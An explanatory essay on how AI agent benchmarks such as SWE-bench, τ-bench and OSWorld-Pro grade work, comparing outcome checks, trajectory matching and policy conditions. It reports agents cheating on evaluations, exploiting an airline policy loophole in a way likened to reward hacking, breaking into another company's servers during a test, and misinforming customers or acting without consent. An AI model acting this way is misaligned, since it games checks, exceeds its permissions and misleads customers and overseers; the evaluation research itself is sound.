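It's debatable whether that patch is wrong. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test arguably checks for something nobody asked for, the same fault OpenAI found in the old tests. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too closely tied to the developers' own fix. They repaired these tests before reporting the 20%. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

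An earlier audit called PatchDiff, which Wu and colleagues summarise, found that 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. Researchers examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51. Much of the dispute over test quality seems to be about requirements that nobody wrote down.

METR (2026) tested whether maintainers, the people in charge of the code, would accept the patches. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a model. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although all 47 had gone into the software. METR therefore scaled the models' results so that the acceptance rate for human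 fixes counted as 100%. On that scale, the share of patches that maintainers accepted was on average 24 points below the share that passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after this adjustment.

In an earlier, smaller study, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of a set of issues, but that none of the patches METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

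Some passing patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure, so these results don't mean that half of the passing patches malfunction. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, an agent that scores 60% will probably handle fewer than 60% of a company's issues.

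METR's maintainers found little evidence of good patches failing. They looked at rejected patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one. OpenAI found much more evidence of this, but it examined tasks that models fail most often, so both results can be right.

The two kinds of error can also offset each other and leave a believable score. Suppose 70 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests wrongly fail seven of them and wrongly pass nine of the 30 incorrect ones. The reported score is 72%, close to the true 70%, but one in eight of the passing patches is incorrect.

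### Scores without solved tasks

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. Agents under test sometimes cheat as well, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count those runs. In an extreme case reported by eWeek (2026), a technology news site, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers the higher figure outside the range its test can measure reliably.

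An agent can also come across the answer during a test without trying to cheat. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured the effect of this by giving three models questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages and planting a document among the search results. In one version the document stated the right answer, and in the other a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. The models scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the right answer planted, so they were often copying. One model's five-point lead over a smaller one disappeared when both had access to the answers. The models were small and fairly old, so the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

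### Testing the checks

The remedy that takes the least work is a reference solution, which is known to be correct and must pass every check. Anthropic recommends one for each task because it shows that the task is solvable and the graders work. It would have exposed the CORE-Bench task with the missing dataset, but not the rounding fault, because a reference answer of 96.124991… passes a check that requires exactly that number. A team needs several different correct solutions to find checks that are too narrow, and reading the transcripts of failed trials is a good way to collect them.

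Deliberately wrong solutions test for the opposite error, where a check passes incorrect work. Every one of them must fail. The simplest is an empty submission. According to the CORE-Bench group, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench once counted empty responses as successful. Run B from the refund example is another useful test, because it passes a check that requires only a call to the identity tool. Checks of the final records also need testing with such runs, since an agent can break a rule and still leave the correct records.

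Yu and colleagues used this method on a large scale. A model wrote plausible patches that passed the existing tests but contained a subtle mistake, then wrote tests to catch those mistakes. On 190 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously accepted patch failed ordinary extra tests. Adding tests for lines of code that had not been run brought the number to 198. A test can run a faulty line without checking what the line produces, and adding tests aimed at the planted mistakes brought the number to 251.

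The grader also has to be out of the agent's reach. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on automatic bug repair in which programs produced patches for the software that runs PHP code, and the patched software was then used in grading its own tests. It is safer to run the checks on a clean copy of the software after the agent has finished, and to keep the tests and expected answers where the agent can't read or change them. Wu and colleagues also recommend keeping the result of every individual test, so that a skipped test doesn't count as a pass.

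Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, turn these precautions into five conditions for a fair check. Their benchmark gives an agent a day's work in a simulated organisation, with language models playing its colleagues. It has 100 tasks and 566 checks, many of them about what the agent may decide or promise. The five conditions also describe what went wrong in the cases above, and in two situations that the refund shop could face:

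| Condition | What it requires | How a check can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowable | The agent could have known what was expected | METR's grader wanted more than the stated target |
| Achievable | The agent could do it from the starting environment | A CORE-Bench paper needed a dataset that had vanished |
| Discriminating | The check fails the behaviour it names and passes what it should | CORE-Bench failed 96.12 |
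| Posed | The run really put the agent in the intended situation | The simulated customer never asks for a refund |
| Decidable | The records of the run are enough for a verdict | The refund database doesn't respond |

In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station and must not offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager approves it in writing. The agent can find this rule in the advertiser's contract, which is among its files. Before using a task, Barres and colleagues confirm that a reference run passes every check and that about seven deliberately wrong paths each fail the checks written for them. After each run, code discards the result if the scripted events didn't happen as planned, such as when a colleague's fixed message never went out.

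For 92.8% of the checks, at least one planted wrong path fails. That is much better than most benchmarks can show, but no planted path fails the other 41 or so. A check that catches one planted mistake may also miss others. A judge gives the verdicts and has to quote its evidence. Code looks up each quotation, and if it can't find one, that counts against the judge's record but doesn't change the verdict.

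### What "deterministic" guarantees

Engineers often prefer code to a model judge because code is deterministic: it gives the same record the same verdict each time, provided nothing else changes. The CORE-Bench group notes that SWE-bench Verified contained flaky tests, which can pass a patch on one run and fail it on another.

A check can give the same wrong verdict every time. In an audit called UTBoost, summarised by Wu and colleagues, researchers corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and this alone changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified. Before the correction, the program misread the same logs in the same way on every run. Running more trials averages out the agent's own variation, but it doesn't fix a faulty check, and CORE-Bench would have failed 96.12 every time. If a judge passes an answer one day and fails it the next, the team knows that something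 needs attention. A faulty contract gives no such warning, so somebody has to compare its verdicts with the work.

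## Booking a flight and the choice between grading results and steps

A tester who wants to know whether an agent booked a flight correctly can inspect the reservation or the tool calls that led to it. The two methods can disagree because agents often reach the same reservation through different tool calls. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, grades the result, and several later benchmarks have followed its design.

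### A simulated customer and a required database

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. In one retail task, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent doesn't see these instructions, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her. It has a policy document and tools that read and change the shop's database. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

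The tools enforce some of the policy. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error. The agent has to apply other rules itself. For example, the airline policy sets the free baggage allowance by membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

When the conversation ends, code calculates the score:

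reward = database match × information given

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the required one. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. To pass the Davis task, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Within its limit of 30 actions, the agent can look up any records in any order, because reading a record doesn't change the database.

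This comparison works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore specified each customer's preferences in enough detail to settle every choice. They ran GPT-4 Turbo on the tasks and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a technical-support domain where the customer has tools too. The agent might ask the simulated customer to turn off airplane mode, which she then does on a mock phone. Each fault comes with code that causes it, code that repairs it and code that tests whether the repair worked. Combining the faults gives 2,285 possible tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Software confirms that each task remains unsolved until the last repair.

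The mock phone also makes the simulated customer more reliable. The customer's error rate was 16% in technical support, compared with 40% in the retail tasks from τ-bench, and its critical error rate was 6%, compared with 12%. Such errors matter in an outcome-based test because an agent that makes no mistakes can still fail if the customer asks for the wrong thing.

The technical-support tasks check conditions such as "the phone has service" instead of comparing the whole database. This allows for more than one acceptable final state, but an unnecessary change elsewhere in the customer's account could go unnoticed. These tasks also don't use action matching, a τ²-bench check that every call in the solution appears somewhere in the run.

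### Three ways to match a path

Action matching is a form of trajectory matching, which compares the agent's calls with a reference path that somebody wrote in advance. There are three common forms:

- **Exact:** the agent makes the reference calls in the reference order and no others.
- **In-order:** the agent makes all the reference calls in the reference order, but it can make other calls as well.
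- **Any-order:** the agent makes all the reference calls, in any order, and can make other calls as well.

Suppose a fictional customer wants the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago next Friday. The reference path uses four of τ-bench's airline tools:

1. `get_user_details` reads the customer's profile and payment methods.
2. `list_all_airports` returns the airport codes.
3. `search_direct_flight` finds the flights.
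4. `book_reservation` makes the booking.

In one run, the agent lists the airports before it reads the profile. In another, it skips the airport list because it already knows the codes. Both runs end with the right reservation. In a third run, the agent follows the reference path and then books the same flight again.

| Run | Exact | In-order | Any-order | End-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference path | pass | pass | pass | pass |
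| Swaps two lookups | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Skips the airport list | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Books the flight twice | fail | pass | pass | fail |

All three forms of matching fail the agent for skipping a lookup it didn't need. The double booking is the only run that harms the customer, yet in-order and any-order matching pass it because they ignore extra calls. Loosening the match can therefore let harmful runs pass while still failing harmless ones.

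Requiring a fixed order becomes less reasonable as the number of independent steps grows. If an agent has to make four lookups and none depends on another, it can start with any of the four, continue with any of the remaining three, and so on:

4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 valid orders

Exact and in-order matching accept only one of the 24 orders. If an agent chose its order at random, they would fail 23 out of 24 correct runs on average, or 96%. Real agents tend to favor certain orders, so the share could be much lower. But a new model may favor different orders from the old one, so its score could drop even though its work is just as good. If one of the four lookups is unnecessary, the other three can be done in six orders, which brings the total to 30 valid sequences.

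It is better to write down only the dependencies that matter. If the flight search needs the codes from the airport list, requiring the list before the search excludes half of the 24 possible orders and lets the agent choose any of the other 12.

### What a required order catches

Anthropic and Google base their advice against rigid tool sequences on experience, and neither gives figures. Google makes an exception for simple tasks with one best solution. If a user asks about today's weather, for example, a test can require the agent to search the web, because an answer from memory would be a guess. For complex tasks, Google suggests having a judge assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

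*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports results from a simulated support desk that handles refunds. In 50 runs with a planted fault, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Each case still ended correctly, so an end-state check would have caught none of the faults. Eight rules about the procedure missed them too. Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule that required all the calls in a set order. It caught all 50 faults and flagged none of the correct runs.

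However, a script had produced those correct runs, and the rule's required order came from the same script. When a language model ran the support desk for 60 episodes, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47 that the other rules had passed. All 47 had ended with the right refund or a correct decision to pass the case to a person. Some runs were flagged for more than one reason. The agent passed the case on more than once in 25 runs, passed it on without checking whether the customer was eligible for a refund in 17, and looked up the customer twice in two.

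A looser rule that required the calls in order but allowed extra ones still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check. Whether these are false alarms is debatable. The written procedure requires the check before the agent moves money, and handing a case to a person doesn't move any. But the procedure also tells the agent to hand ineligible customers to a person, which seems to assume that it has checked. The other ten runs only contained extra calls. Repeated handovers might annoy the staff, but few companies would consider them as bad as a wrong refund.

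Checking for the required order caught a fault that end-state checks can't detect, but it also flagged more than half of the runs that had otherwise passed. A narrower rule that the agent must read the policy before issuing a refund should catch the planted fault whenever a refund follows, without flagging a second handover.

### Outcome checks on 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, an outcome-based benchmark. Its 507 tasks include changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim and giving an employee access to an application. A run passes only if the agent made all the required changes and no unwanted ones. For 30 tasks, the agent's final reply must also meet written criteria, such as making a required disclosure or keeping information confidential. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence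 of tool calls.

The tasks were hard even though agents could choose their own steps. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of all trials, but it succeeded in all twenty attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts but only 10.9% every time. Thinkingbox has no reference paths, so penalties for harmless changes in the steps can't explain this inconsistency.

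### A loophole in the airline's policy

An end-state check still depends on what its author expected, as Claude Opus 4.5 showed on an airline task in τ²-bench. In the task, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the agent is expected to refuse.

Opus 4.5 found another sentence in the policy that allows customers to change cabin on any reservation, including basic economy. It planned to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flights, since the ban wouldn't apply to the upgraded ticket. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

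Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the solution as insightful and legitimate. It adds that in other contexts, a clever way around an intended limit could count as reward hacking, where a model exploits the wording of a rule or the design of a score. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, a longer report on the model's testing, is more critical. It acknowledges that the behaviour conflicted with the policy's apparent intent, and mentions that the agent could downgrade the ticket again after changing the flights.

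An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody can change them would probably prefer the outcome the benchmark requires. Someone who reads the policy literally would accept Opus 4.5's. Comparing databases can't settle which outcome is right, because the required database already contains the task author's answer. The method assumes that a policy allows only one outcome, but this one allowed two. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to refine the original τ-bench tasks, and a stronger model can find a route that GPT-4 Turbo never tried. They acknowledge that using GPT-4 Turbo may have introduced some bias.

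A plain refusal may not always be the correct response in the benchmark. The system card describes a second loophole, in which Opus 4.5 cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one. But in an example from the original τ-bench paper, the agent is supposed to refuse to change a basic economy flight and then propose cancelling and rebooking. The policy may allow cancellation for one booking and not the other, but a grader who knew only that basic economy flights can't be changed could easily get one of these cases wrong.

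Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, fixing the loopholes along with other faults, and sent the changes to the benchmark's authors. Its scores for two models were:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |

The corrections turned a practical tie into a ten-point lead. Some of the gain came from corrections unrelated to the loopholes, so the effect of the loopholes alone is unknown. The corrections also came from the company that sells both models. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

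Grading the steps would not have solved the problem. When the right response is to refuse, the reference path contains only lookups. Exact matching would fail Opus 4.5 just as the database check did. In-order and any-order matching ignore extra calls, so they would pass it, but they would also pass an agent that found a way to change the ticket directly.

Opus 4.5 did stop using the loopholes when Anthropic clarified the policy by stating that its aim was to prevent any route to a modification. A company that finds a disputed result like this one should first decide what it wants, then change the policy and the check together.

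### Partial credit, diagnosis and efficiency

A failed end-state check shows neither how far the agent got nor what went wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues try to show both in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), for agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They divide 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. Under outcome grading, an agent that fails at the ninth subgoal gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a judge reads the whole run, including the screenshots, and decides which subgoals the agent completed.

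Grading whole tasks and grading subgoals can produce very different scores. MiniMax M3 completed every feasible subgoal in 28.9% of the tasks, but it completed 52.5% of all feasible subgoals. Partial credit can also change how models compare. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly the same share of whole tasks, 75.7% and 74.8%, but Sol completed 93.1% of the subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%.

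That second comparison needs some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge. Wang and colleagues are reassured that Sol's grades placed it below four other models on whole tasks, but the three GPT-5.6 models have the three highest scores on subgoals. They may be better at subgoals, but the scores can't rule out that the judge favours models from its own family.

Grading steps is particularly useful for diagnosis. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the share of whole tasks completed rose only from 76.7% to 77.7%, but the share of drag and move actions that made progress towards a subgoal rose from 41.0% to 74.3%. A developer looking only at whole tasks would have missed the improvement in these actions. Google similarly complains that scores on large benchmarks move by a few points and nobody knows why. It recommends adding small tests of single actions, such as whether a coding agent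 runs the validator after editing a build file.

However, the OSWorld-Pro judge is less reliable at judging whether a step made progress than whether it completed a subgoal. On a 100-point measure of agreement with human labels, it scored 94.3 for completion, close to the 97.6 of independent human reviewers. For progress, it scored 74.7, while the reviewers scored 94.1. The change in Opus 4.8's dragging is large enough that it is probably real, but small differences between action types may not be.

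Outcome grading also doesn't measure wasted effort. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point got stuck for 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. Cost can vary even more than the number of steps. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks, 74.4% and 74.8%, but Luna cost $0.51 per task and Sol cost $9.56. Measuring cost doesn't require a judge or a reference path, so a team can easily report it alongside outcome scores.

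Counting calls doesn't show which of them were useful. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) addresses this with *TAE-Bench*, a benchmark of 191 long tasks. For each task, people draw a graph of all the evidence an agent may legitimately need. A call earns credit if it obtains some of that evidence or enables a later call that does. In the Boston booking, reading the profile and searching for flights would earn credit in either order, while listing airports whose codes the agent already knew probably wouldn't.

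OSWorld-Pro avoids the problem of the 24 orders differently, by including only tasks in which each subgoal depends on the one before it. This makes its partial credit fairer, but the method may not suit a task with several independent lookups. Its scores also don't show that grading steps is stricter than grading outcomes. Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the older, outcome-based OSWorld, but those tasks were different and usually had a single subgoal.

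### When a step should decide the verdict

A team can get most of these benefits without letting the steps decide whether a run passes. Thinkingbox grades outcomes, and Li and colleagues then use the transcripts to classify the failures. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures were mainly problems with tools, such as continuing after a failed lookup as if it had worked. Another 10.3% were wrong changes to the records. Yao and colleagues manually classified 36 failures of a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. These classifications help a developer decide what to fix, and a mistake in them doesn't change a model's score.

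But when a requirement is about the steps themselves, the steps need to be graded, not just used for diagnosis. In τ-bench, the agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before it processes a return. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this and still get full marks, and Mohammadi cites later work that found procedural violations in τ-bench runs that were scored as successes. Many Thinkingbox tasks probably have the same gap, since most don't check the conversation.

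An agent can also commit a violation just by reading data. If an airline agent opens another passenger's booking out of confusion, the database doesn't change, so an end-state check still passes. Allowing extra lookups, as τ-bench does, is sensible when grading a booking but would be a poor way to judge whether an agent respects privacy.

Sometimes the agent also reaches the right result by unacceptable means. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation. Graders should not count a correct answer obtained that way as a success, or treat the break-in as only diagnostic information.

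A correct result may also be weak evidence of how the agent will handle a harder case. When Yao and colleagues took away the policy document, GPT-4o's score on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there evidently didn't depend on reading the policy. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, the score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent that ignores the policy could do well on easy tasks but fail with customers whose cases depend on an unusual rule. Adding more tasks that depend on such rules would be a better remedy than a reference path, because they test whether the agent can use the policy, not just whether it opened the document.

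For the remaining cases, a team can ask whether it would object to a skipped step or a forbidden one even if the result was right. An airline has no reason to care whether the agent listed the airports, but it would care if the agent charged a customer who hadn't agreed to the booking. The check can then be a narrow contract, such as "confirmation before booking", which still lets the agent make its four lookups in any of the 24 orders.

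## τ-bench successes that broke the rules

If agents often skip required steps, such as asking the customer to confirm a return, a high τ-bench score may include many runs that a company would not accept. Several groups have looked for broken rules in runs that τ-bench or τ²-bench scored as successes. They found many, though the totals depend heavily on what they counted.

### What the agent saw, said and did

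In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Each model tried each task four times, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. The researchers, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, made four comparisons for every run, as part of a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation:

| Check | What it compares | A failure from the airline runs |
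|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | Changing a trip's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent says about it | Describing a "48-hour free cancellation window" that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says and what it does | Never making a transfer that the customer had accepted |
| Data faithfulness | What the tools return and what the agent says | Quoting a total of $282 when the tools imply $542 |

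A GPT-5 judge made the comparisons. It read the policy, the expected answer and the transcript, and gave each check a pass or a fail. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. A run has to pass all six checks to remain a success:

adjusted success = τ-bench success × the six checks

Each factor is 0 or 1. Cao and colleagues call a τ-bench success that fails any of the checks a "corrupt success". These are their results before and after the adjustment:

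| Model and domain | Success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, airline | 60% → 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| GPT-5, retail | 79% → 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% → 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% → 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% → 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% → 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |

No model completed more than 24% of the tasks cleanly in all four attempts. The adjustment also changed the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral went from seven points ahead of Kimi to 11 points behind.

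### Reading the 131 airline cases

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on 124 of them. The worst would hurt a real customer or the airline. Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his agreement and then charged his gift card $209. Kimi told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. Another customer falsely told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed a regular membership, but still called her a Gold member in its note when it transferred her to a human agent. In all three cases, the final database was exactly as required.

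Other cases are much less serious. The judge flagged one Kimi run because the agent said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention that the customer could upgrade the cabin. It flagged another Kimi run for a statement about cancellation that didn't refer to the policy.

The human reading wasn't always consistent either. On the same task, GPT-5 and Mistral both told the customer that she couldn't add insurance after booking. Cao and colleagues mark this as correct for GPT-5 and as a fabrication for Mistral. In both runs, the simulated customer confirmed a request and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Cao and colleagues blame the simulator in GPT-5's case but count the missing action against Mistral. Both runs had other faults, so judging them consistently wouldn't change either overall verdict.

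One accusation in the $69 case also looks wrong. Cao and colleagues say Mistral made up the original fare of $131, since the customer had paid $161. But the new fare was $340, and subtracting the $209 charge gives an original fare of $131. Mistral probably had the original fare right, and its mistake was estimating the new fare at $200 instead of looking it up.

The size of the problem depends on which faults should disqualify a run. With 50 airline tasks and four attempts at each, every model had 200 runs, and the success rates imply the approximate counts below. The last column counts only failures of policy compliance:

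| Model | Successes | Any of the six faults | Policy compliance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 | 32 (27%) | 13 (11%) |
| Kimi | 96 | 36 (38%) | 14 (15%) |
| Mistral | 80 | 63 (78%) | 23 (29%) |

The narrower rule cuts the totals by more than half, but it doesn't reliably separate harmful runs from harmless ones. It excludes runs in which the agent's only fault was giving the customer false information, and it includes needless transfers to a human. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all violations as equally serious and suggest weighting them by risk.

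Errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the violations. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. An agent can match such a key only by breaking the policy. This might explain one of Mistral's cases, in which it cancelled a booking for an ineligible reason and still got full marks. It isn't clear how many of the 131 cases have this cause.

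The judge's treatment of GPT-5 is harder to check. GPT-5 was itself the judge, and it had the lowest rate of corrupt successes. Human readers confirmed most of the violations the judge flagged, but they read only flagged runs. Cao and colleagues report no such reading of the roughly 88 GPT-5 airline successes that the judge passed. If 20 of those also contained violations, GPT-5's rate would be 43%, higher than the 38% reported for Kimi. The judge's recall is unknown for all three models, so their true rates could be higher than reported.

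### AgentPex and a rule about message format

AgentPex, a Microsoft tool, gives an even higher figure. It uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions, then uses model judges to look for violations in the transcript. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) applied it to 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) had at least one violation.

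Most of the violations, 449 of 723, were Claude writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which is against the agent's instructions. Claude did this more than three times per run on average, so these violations alone could account for most of the 48 runs. GPT-4.1 did it 29 times and o4-mini never did. A company might have a technical reason for the rule, but breaking it usually doesn't harm the customer.

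In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. AgentPex objected to four messages and to remarks such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It also objected that the agent hadn't looked up the bookings again after cancelling them. The requirement to look them up again came from a plan that a model had written for the task, so this part of AgentPex is a form of trajectory matching. Checking again would be sensible if cancellations sometimes fail silently, but requiring it was a guess.

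AgentPex also found more serious faults. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity. In eleven others, Claude did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, as when it correctly wrote that $248 + $259 = $507. A count of runs with "at least one violation" does not distinguish an unverified account change from a correct sum done without the calculator.

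Sharma and colleagues recognise the problem and want agent instructions to separate mandatory rules from advice. They warn that developers will ignore alerts if minor style issues appear next to security failures. They also point out that AgentPex can penalise the same mistake twice, because it may extract one instruction as both a formatting rule and an ordering rule. This lowers a run's score but doesn't affect the count of 48.

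### Checks that agents skipped

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for a narrower fault, in which the agent reaches the correct result without checking that the policy allows it. Suppose the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer who wants to cancel a ticket says she bought it this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking. If she told the truth, the result is correct, but the agent would have done the same for a customer who lied.

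The IBM researchers used a tool that turns the written policy into code. For a cancellation, the code looks up the booking and compares its date with the current time. The researchers replayed this code for every call that changed the database and searched the earlier transcript for the lookups the code needed. If the agent had never obtained that information but the final database was still correct, they counted the run as a near-miss.

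A near-miss is a run in which the agent took an action the policy allowed but did so without enough information. Six models were tested on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Among runs that included a state-changing call, the share of near-misses ranged from 8% for Qwen2.5-72b to 17% for GPT-5-chat. Among all runs, it ranged from 4% to 8.5%.

The result also depends on which model writes the search code. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by two models and found near-misses in 7% of each model's runs. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, so the team used it for the main results. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% and 20%, mostly because it missed lookups the agents had made. Agents most often skipped looking up a flight's status, which uses a tool the researchers had added to the benchmark.

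Counting calls instead of runs can give much larger numbers. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, by its own measure, a lookup was missing before 25.4% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks and 47.6% in retail, in successful runs by an ordinary agent. The two studies also differ in other ways, so counting calls explains only part of the gap.

An end-state check can expose this habit if some of the simulated customers lie. If a customer says she booked this morning but actually booked three days ago, an agent that trusts her cancels a ticket it shouldn't, and the final database is wrong. A team could write a truthful and an untruthful version of each eligibility task, and an agent that never checks would fail the untruthful half. This doesn't work for rules about consent or privacy. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, points out that a final database can't show whether the agent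 disclosed protected information.

### The same refund graded three ways

For such rules, a team can use conditions that every acceptable run must satisfy, like the airline's "confirmation before booking". Written this way, "check eligibility before money moves" becomes:

for every refund at step t, an eligibility check succeeded at some earlier step s < t

Take the refund for Dana Ruiz's $64 kettle again, and suppose the required end state is a single $64 refund and a closed ticket. The reference path verifies her identity, reads the order, reads the refund policy, pays the refund and closes the ticket with a message to her. The alternative is to check the end state and add three conditions:

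1. Before any refund, an identity check on this customer has succeeded.
2. Before any refund, the agent has obtained the order details and the policy that applies to them.
3. Any refund amount that the agent tells the customer is the amount it pays.

Here are five possible runs, all of which end with the right refund. The reference path uses exact matching.

| Run | End state alone | Reference path | End state plus conditions |
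|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference path | pass | pass | pass |
| Reads the policy before the order | pass | fail | pass |
| Reads the order twice | pass | fail | pass |
| Pays first, then reads the policy | pass | fail | **fail** |
| Follows the path but promises Ruiz $84 | pass | pass | **fail** |

The end-state check passes all five runs. The reference-path check fails two harmless runs and, because it compares only tool calls, passes the run that misinforms Ruiz. The conditions fail the two runs that should worry a shop, and they allow the three steps before the refund in any order.

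Conditions need careful wording. The second condition requires the agent to obtain information rather than make a particular tool call, because it may learn the order date from a list of all the customer's orders. If the checking code misses a lookup, it can raise a false alarm, as happened with GPT-5.1-Codex. Code can easily check the third condition if the agent enters the amount in a fixed field, but a judge may have to read it if the agent gives it in free text.

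Some evidence suggests that well-written conditions cause few false alarms. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a version of τ²-bench's airline policy written as conditions on each database change. The conditions blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. Mohammadi's strict call-order rule, by comparison, flagged more than half of the runs that had passed the other checks. Reference solutions are an easy test, though, because they contain none of the unusual but valid routes that real agents take.

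Evaluators can also check many conditions on live traffic, where nobody has prepared a correct final database. These checks are most useful when the tools don't enforce the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) contrasts a retail tool that rejects a forbidden cancellation with an airline tool that might check only that the booking exists and then cancel it without returning an error.

### Conditions in newer benchmarks

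Two benchmarks from late 2026 use this approach with current models. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases built from the records of patient advocates, who help patients get care that a clinician has recommended. An agent might have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and place the order. It can take any route, but it must get permission for protected actions, have evidence for the facts it uses and avoid prohibited actions. Code checks each action as it happens, and no judge affects the grade.

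Fourteen models made 1,974 runs, and 921 reached every required outcome. Of those 921, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passed all the checks in 52.5%. The most common fault was missing permission, usually the patient's consent.

In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his primary care office. Opus 5 then booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and member number, and incorrectly said that his signed consent covered the appointment. Few people would call this a matter of format, but a grader that checked only the final state would have counted the run as a success.

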